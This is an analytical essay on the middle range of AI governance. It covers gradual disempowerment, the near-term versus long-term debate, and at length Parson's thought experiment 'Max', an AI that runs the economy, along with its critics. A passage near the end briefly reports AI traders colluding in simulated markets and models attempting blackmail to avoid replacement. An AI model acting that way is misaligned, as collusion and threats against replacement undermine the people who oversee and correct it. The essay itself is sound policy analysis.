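The wider argument of Kulveit and colleagues challenges the upper boundary of the middle range. They hold that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and states need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. They argue that if AI replaces these people, consumers will have less to spend and the state will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Some countries that rely on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens.

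This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. People as a whole can still lose influence, until they may be unable to secure even basic necessities. Much of this process belongs to the middle range under the control test, yet it could end in an existential catastrophe.

The best defence of the 2019 definition is that it classifies AI by who directs it, regardless of how bad the results could be. Parson and his co-authors expected severe disruption even from AI under human control. On this reading, gradual disempowerment is a strong reason to study the middle range, but it also means that researchers cannot leave existential risk to the people who study superintelligence. The Edmonton workgroup's self-owning enterprises would make the boundary even less clear, since Kulveit and colleagues list AI systems that effectively own themselves among the ways people might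 lose economic power.

The two groups also disagree about mass unemployment. Parson and colleagues thought it might be liberating in a more equal society that no longer tied income to jobs, just as most rich democracies don't tie health insurance to jobs. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that the state gains economic leverage over people who live on its payments. Public health insurance is an imperfect comparison, because the citizens who receive it still supply most of the state's taxes and labour. The Edmonton proposal would need another source of citizen power, and Parson and colleagues hoped that loyal agents and AI-assisted democracy would provide one.

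Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the disempowerment scenario is too mechanical because it includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who organise against the change. Beliefs about AI can also alter events before the technology does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. The objection is serious because workers and voters have often resisted unwelcome change.

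Kulveit and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They replied that companies growing rich from AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, making resistance harder to organise. Whether resistance works may therefore depend on when it comes. A strike loses nearly all its power once employers no longer need workers, which is another example of Collingridge's dilemma.

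### Does the calendar matter?

Researchers in the two clusters often argued about which deserved more attention. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that their dispute was a poor use of effort. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) asked whether the period between could give them common ground. He built on the definition by Parson and colleagues, and thanked Parson and Re for comments.

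Baum's hypothesis was that AI in some intermediate period is important by the standards of both camps. He recognised that it might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too minor for futurists. The evidence he found was mixed:

- Institutions gave the strongest support, because they tend to last. The permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War, so rules for AI made now could still be in force when far more capable systems arrive.
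- Cooperation among developers was harder to judge. Treaties are difficult to negotiate and software is difficult to restrict, while the industry's own initiatives were still young.
- For companies, much depended on whether research towards human-level AI would also earn money in the short term. If it did, governing that research would be harder.
- Armed forces plan decades ahead and had already begun to study advanced AI.

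The answer to the commercial question now looks like yes, since companies sell general-purpose models while they develop more capable ones. Baum did not survey presentists or futurists, so he showed only that they had reasons to care about the middle period.

Baum also questioned both boundaries of the middle range. AI was arguably operating on a large scale already, and superintelligence might remain under human control. Parson and colleagues set the lower boundary at a scale large enough to change what a decision does, for example by taking power from those who used to make it, so size alone does not meet it. Some systems may have passed that point by 2019. Baum's second point is harder to answer, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owner would count as middle-range AI, however extraordinary its abilities. This is odd but defensible for questions of governance, where the main worry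 about such a machine would be who owned it. Baum thought the definition reasonable for that purpose.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to dividing the field by time at all. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, an algorithm already in use could entrench an inequality for generations.

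Prunkl and Whittlestone praised Parson's project for stating its priorities clearly, but its definition of the middle range has some of the ambiguity they criticized. The project defined the range by "some combination" of time and intensity, so two people could agree that an effect belongs there for quite different reasons. The definition still works if timing is removed from it. Researchers can judge an effect by its scale and by how much control people have over it, and record separately how soon it might occur and how certain it is.

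### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and the gradual disempowerment argument cast doubt on the middle range from opposite directions. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods from making products, and both from the slower process of people adopting and adapting to those products. They see a big gap between what models can do and what products deliver. If AI spreads as earlier technologies did, societies may have time to deal with its effects as they appear.

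Some of the Claude Code evidence supports him. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The Decoder compares the agent's running times with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is loose, because an agent may finish five hours of human work in much less time. The figures also date from early in the year, so they probably understate how long agents now work.

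*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies. Even if they did, the middle range would still be worth studying, because normal technologies have transformed societies before. Slow adoption would give governments more time to prepare, but they would have to use that time before companies and agencies came to depend on AI systems.

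## Max, an imagined AI that runs the economy

Max is Parson's most detailed example of the middle range. In the 2020 paper, he asked whether an AI could run a whole economy better than markets do, and better than the central planning that failed in the twentieth century. He meant this as a thought experiment, not a proposal. He began with no view on whether Max would be good for people and concluded that it could be good or bad for them, depending on its design. Earlier writers tended to be sure of the answer but gave few details of how an AI planner would work, so he concentrated on those details.

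### The calculation debate

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Without private ownership of factories and machines, there would be no market prices for them, so planners would not be able to tell whether steel was worth more in railways or in hospitals. Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error until supply matched demand. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the knowledge planners need is scattered among millions of people. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) explain in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, he thought much of it was too local, too short-lived or too hard to put into words for any central authority to collect. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that computers had made the problem easy. Neither side could prove its case, because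 each relied on guesses about future technology. The collapse of Soviet planning made the question seem uninteresting.

Parson thought it was worth reopening because AI had improved, companies had far more data about what people do, and firms such as Amazon already coordinated huge operations by algorithm. To keep the exercise manageable, he made several assumptions:

- **Computation is unlimited.** Max can solve any well-defined problem, even one that involves billions of people and goods.
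- **Data are limited.** Max has to get them from somewhere, and collecting them may be costly or harmful.
- **Goods are still scarce.** Production still uses up materials, and even perfect factories cannot give everyone high social status. People therefore have budgets, and goods have prices.
- **People choose what to consume.** Max can make suggestions but cannot give orders. Free choice is valuable in itself, and it also shows Max what people want.
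- **Some people still work,** though perhaps far fewer than today.
- **Firms still exist,** with human or AI managers. Max operates outside them, in their dealings with one another and with customers.

### Three versions of Max

Quantity Max works like a Soviet planner with a perfect computer. It sends every firm its workers and materials, along with a quota. Its plan is consistent, but managers know things that Max does not and have their own interests, so they can cut quality, skim off supplies, mistreat workers or pollute. More computing power does not help, because Max lacks the information that managers are hiding. Max could control them more tightly, but then there would be little reason to have human managers.

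Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide what to buy and make. Managers have a reason to look for cheaper methods because they keep some of the resulting profit. Lange's plan gave them a weaker incentive, since it would have taxed away a firm's entire surplus. But Price Max has to work out independently what markets already reveal about resources, technologies and preferences. Parson compared this to a character in a Borges story independently writing *Don Quixote*.

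Parson preferred Pigovian Max, which lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adjusts it. A Pigovian tax or subsidy, named after the economist A. C. Pigou, equals a transaction's externality, the cost or benefit to people outside it, so that the price reflects the full effect on society. Fossil fuels and toxic chemicals would cost more, while education and health care would cost less. Buyers would see the adjustment on a phone or shop display before buying. The adjustment might be close to zero for many goods.

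### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good costs a seller 8 to make and that making it does 3 worth of harm to the neighbours. Its full cost to society is then 11.

| Value to the buyer | Joint gain to buyer and seller | Gain to society after the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −1 |
| 14 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 |

In an ordinary market, all three buyers could buy the good, but the sale to the buyer who values it at 10 leaves society worse off by 1. If Max adds a charge of 3, that buyer would have to pay at least 11 and wouldn't buy, while the other two sales would still be worthwhile.

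Max could also tax the gains that remain. Selling to the buyer who values the good at 20 creates a surplus of 9, so Max can take a tax of 5 and both sides still have a reason to trade. An ordinary tax prevents some worthwhile sales, and economists call the lost value deadweight loss. Parson suggested that Max could avoid this loss entirely by fitting the tax to each transaction.

The tax depends on knowing what the good is worth to each buyer. If Max thinks a buyer values it at 20 but the true figure is 14, the same tax of 5 is larger than the surplus of 3, so the sale does not happen and society loses that surplus. Buyers would also have good reason to understate how much they want the good. The charge for harm is much less vulnerable to these problems, because Max can set it at 3 without knowing what anyone would pay.

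### Removing rents

Max's other main job is to deal with market power, which lets firms collect rents, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use. The remedy depends on the cause:

- **Artificial barriers.** Firms have too many ways of keeping out competitors for Max to police them all. It would take the rents instead, so that the effort no longer pays.
- **Scale and networks.** One large electricity grid is cheaper than several small ones. Max would let the big firm dominate but stop it from overcharging, much as regulators already do with utilities.
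- **Intellectual property.** Governments create these monopolies on purpose, to reward invention. Max could pay inventors with wages, prizes or a premium on each use of their work.

Rents are harder to identify than this scheme implies. Parson acknowledged that the line between a rent and a normal return depends partly on how risky the business is. A film studio may need one big hit to pay for several failures, and it might stop making films if Max took the profit from the hit. Online platforms are also difficult because many provide services in exchange for personal data instead of money, which leaves no price for Max to adjust. Parson left that problem partly to separate laws on data.

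### What could go wrong

#### Data and innovation

Parson was confident that firms' sensors and accounts could supply most of the production data. He was less sure about tacit knowledge, skills people have but cannot explain. He assumed better sensors, incentives for honest reporting and penalties for lying would keep the problem manageable, and called this "a contestable assumption".

Later work gives the assumption some support. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can learn tacit skills from records of experts at work, and that Walmart's headquarters can now learn from sales data what only a local shopkeeper used to know. They note that AI has done worse in rare situations and with unusual tastes, though they expect these gaps to shrink.

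Pigovian Max needs less of this information because market prices already contain much of it. But people who know that Max will adjust a deal may bargain less carefully or rig the initial price. To check for this, Max might have to calculate some prices itself, which would make it more like Price Max.

Max also cannot observe demand for a product that nobody sells. It could encourage small experiments by offering favourable prices, then watch what people buy. For larger advances, Max could do research itself, but Parson worried that a steady flow of machine inventions might discourage human creators. These inventions might also remove some of the frustration that leads people to change their society.

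#### Individual prices

If Max sets a separate adjustment for every transaction, it can charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more. It can also impose what Parson called an "unhappy worker tax" on firms whose managers make their workers miserable. Somebody will then want to tax grumpy people, or people with unpopular religious beliefs. A system that sets the price of people's labour and of everything they buy can punish them for almost anything without a law against it. Parson described this power as "unassailable, individualized tyranny".

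Setting one adjustment for each class of similar goods would greatly reduce the danger. It would lose little where each item does about the same harm. Max would have to give up the perfectly fitted tax and the help for poorer buyers, but governments can pursue both aims in other ways.

#### The objective

A Max that only corrected market failures might not need a general definition of social welfare. A more ambitious one would. Parson proposed that a personal AI agent should tell Max how economic decisions affect its user, and that a democratic process should then set four parameters:

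1. how much extra weight to give people who are worse off;
2. how much the future counts compared with the present;
3. how cautious to be about bad outcomes;
4. how much the environment and other non-economic goods count compared with consumption.

He thought these choices were simple enough for a legislature, an election campaign or a jury of randomly chosen citizens. Their effects can still be hard to see. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, for example, harm a century from now counts for about 37 per cent of the same harm today, and at 5 per cent it counts for less than 1 per cent.

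The objective would also be a target for manipulation, because anyone who could change it even slightly could become immensely rich or reshape society. The bias might pass for neutral calculation. Four public numbers leave little room for special favours, but favours could be hidden in the many obscure technical steps between those numbers and the price of a tin of paint. Parson could offer only vigilance, transparency and a right of appeal as safeguards.

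He also took for granted that Max would faithfully pursue whatever objective it had. Robson and Tosi doubt this in *AI and Political Economy*, citing AI traders that colluded in simulated stock markets and models that attempted blackmail to avoid replacement.

### Do markets create knowledge?

Economists in Hayek's tradition object that the information a planner needs does not exist until people trade. Davidson (2024) gives the peer-reviewed version of this objection in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*. He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who observes that you probably do not know what you would pay for a can of sparkling water until you are standing in a café after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Even a very intelligent planner cannot know a preference that has not yet formed. Davidson also argues that AI learns from the past while entrepreneurs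 look for what nobody has noticed. Some of his evidence on the limits of language models is out of date, but the sparkling water example does not depend on it.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* applies the same reasoning to new products. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère cite the Max paper as an example of an old dream of managing the economy and describe prices as the output of a process of discovery.

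The argument also has support from the AI company Thinking Machines, which wrote that gathering knowledge for "a centralized intelligence" runs into the same difficulty as central planning (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2026).

Davidson argues that large firms can plan because outside markets give them prices and information. In 1924, for example, General Motors found that it had no reliable data on sales of its own cars and hired an outside firm to supply figures on new registrations. Amazon's success at planning within a market economy, which Parson cites as evidence, therefore does not show that anyone could plan without one.

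#### Is the criticism fair to Pigovian Max?

Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke name Parson in Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, which ran in the Wall Street Journal in July 2025. They accurately write that Max "overlays markets" with taxes and subsidies to neutralise externalities, but their short description leaves out Max's work on market power.

The rest of the article is less fair to Parson. They call his paper one of three "manifestos", although he left open whether anyone should build Max. They also present all three as plans to help replace prices and free markets, but Pigovian Max keeps and depends on private firms, voluntary trade and market prices. Under it, Morita could still launch the Walkman and see whether it sold. Much of their argument applies better to Price Max, and Parson preferred the Pigovian version partly because it lets markets produce the prices.

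Some of the criticism does apply to Max. Tupy and Boettke warn that businesses may invest less if they fear expropriation or rules they cannot understand, which is a problem for a system that takes rents. Sony's early profit on the Walkman might have looked like a rent, since a new product has few rivals at first. Max would have to determine whether the profit came from discovery or from shutting out competitors, with no similar product for comparison.

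The case for having Max charge for harm is stronger. Pollution has no market price for Max to discover or distort, so someone has to estimate its cost. Parson conceded that current estimates are crude, but governments already rely on them, and Max could at least copy their methods. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* rejects AI planning but says people must still compare institutions. The fair comparison for this part of Max is with today's environmental taxes and regulators.

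Two other objections concern the thought experiment itself. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) predicts that millions of AI agents will trade in future markets, so more computing power will also make the economy more complex. Parson avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computation, but he did not consider how skilfully such agents might game Max's adjustments. Cosmos Institute accepts thought experiments that grant one or two premises but warns that each additional premise makes them less useful. Besides unlimited computation, the Max paper assumes that tacit knowledge is manageable, that rents are fairly easy to observe, and that market prices stay reliable once Max starts using them. Parson stated these assumptions openly, but together they are a lot to accept.

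### Who would build it

Parson described three ways in which something like Max might come about:

- **A political decision.** A state could adopt Max all at once. Voters would want proof that it worked, which would require years of publicly supported testing, and firms that profit from pollution or market power would resist. He thought this very unlikely without a severe economic crisis.
- **Small beginnings.** A close-knit community, or a country with large state holdings such as Norway, could try a limited version. It would have to prevent black markets and adjust the prices of outside trade, or people would simply buy elsewhere.
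- **A takeover of private systems.** A few companies might come to plan so much of the economy that the public found their power intolerable, and the state could then seize their AI systems and data. This would be a revolutionary change, with the risk of violence that revolutions bring.

He also suggested more limited versions. One of them, "Capital Max", would adjust the price of investment and compete with Wall Street.

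The early stages of the takeover route need no decision by anyone. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes Przemysław Pałka's warning that a market economy could become an algorithmically planned one "almost by accident". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer a mechanism. In their model, a headquarters gains from coordinating many local sites, but only those whose information it can process. Suppose that it can handle *K* of *N* sites, that coordination multiplies the value of an investment by *λ*, and that a local manager working alone could secure a share *α* of the uncoordinated value. Once AI can transfer local knowledge, central ownership is better if

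*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 sites and an *α* of 0.2, coordination must multiply value about 12 times if headquarters can handle 10 sites, but only about 1.2 times if it can handle all 100. AI that processes more information therefore favours larger and more centralised firms. The model treats all sites as alike, and some of the supporting evidence, such as the growth of big retail chains, predates modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that concentrated economic power can become concentrated political power.

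Parson's main worry was that companies that control powerful AI could use it to gain wealth and influence, and then use those to build more powerful AI. This could happen without a machine improving itself or escaping control. He thought it could end in violent upheaval or in a slow loss of welfare and hope. Society might also never develop the most beneficial uses of AI, because companies build tools to predict what people will buy, whereas Max would need to know what makes their lives better.

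Parson concluded that governments should invest heavily and early in AI built for public benefit, though he gave no budget. He suggested that this might be the paper's most radical idea. Such a programme could not measure its success by the growth of local technology companies, or assume that the public could easily adapt commercial systems later. He recognised that a state could misuse the same power, so public money would not remove the danger.

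Evgeny Morozov raises a deeper objection from the left in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, arguing that socialists wrongly treat technology as neutral equipment that better institutions can redirect. Commercial choices shape a language model's training data, its conversational style and the standards for what it may say. People's values also change as they use AI, so a society cannot settle its values before applying them to the technology. Part of this argument supports Parson, who doubted that private systems would readily serve public aims.

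Morozov was criticizing the economist Aaron Benanav, who wants democratic boards to direct investment by several criteria at once. *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* quotes Benanav's complaint that Morozov had misdescribed his plan as one in which society fixes its values, assigns them weights and has administrators apply them. That description fits Max much better. Parson allowed for people to revise the four parameters regularly, but they would do so in an economy whose prices Max had already helped to shape.
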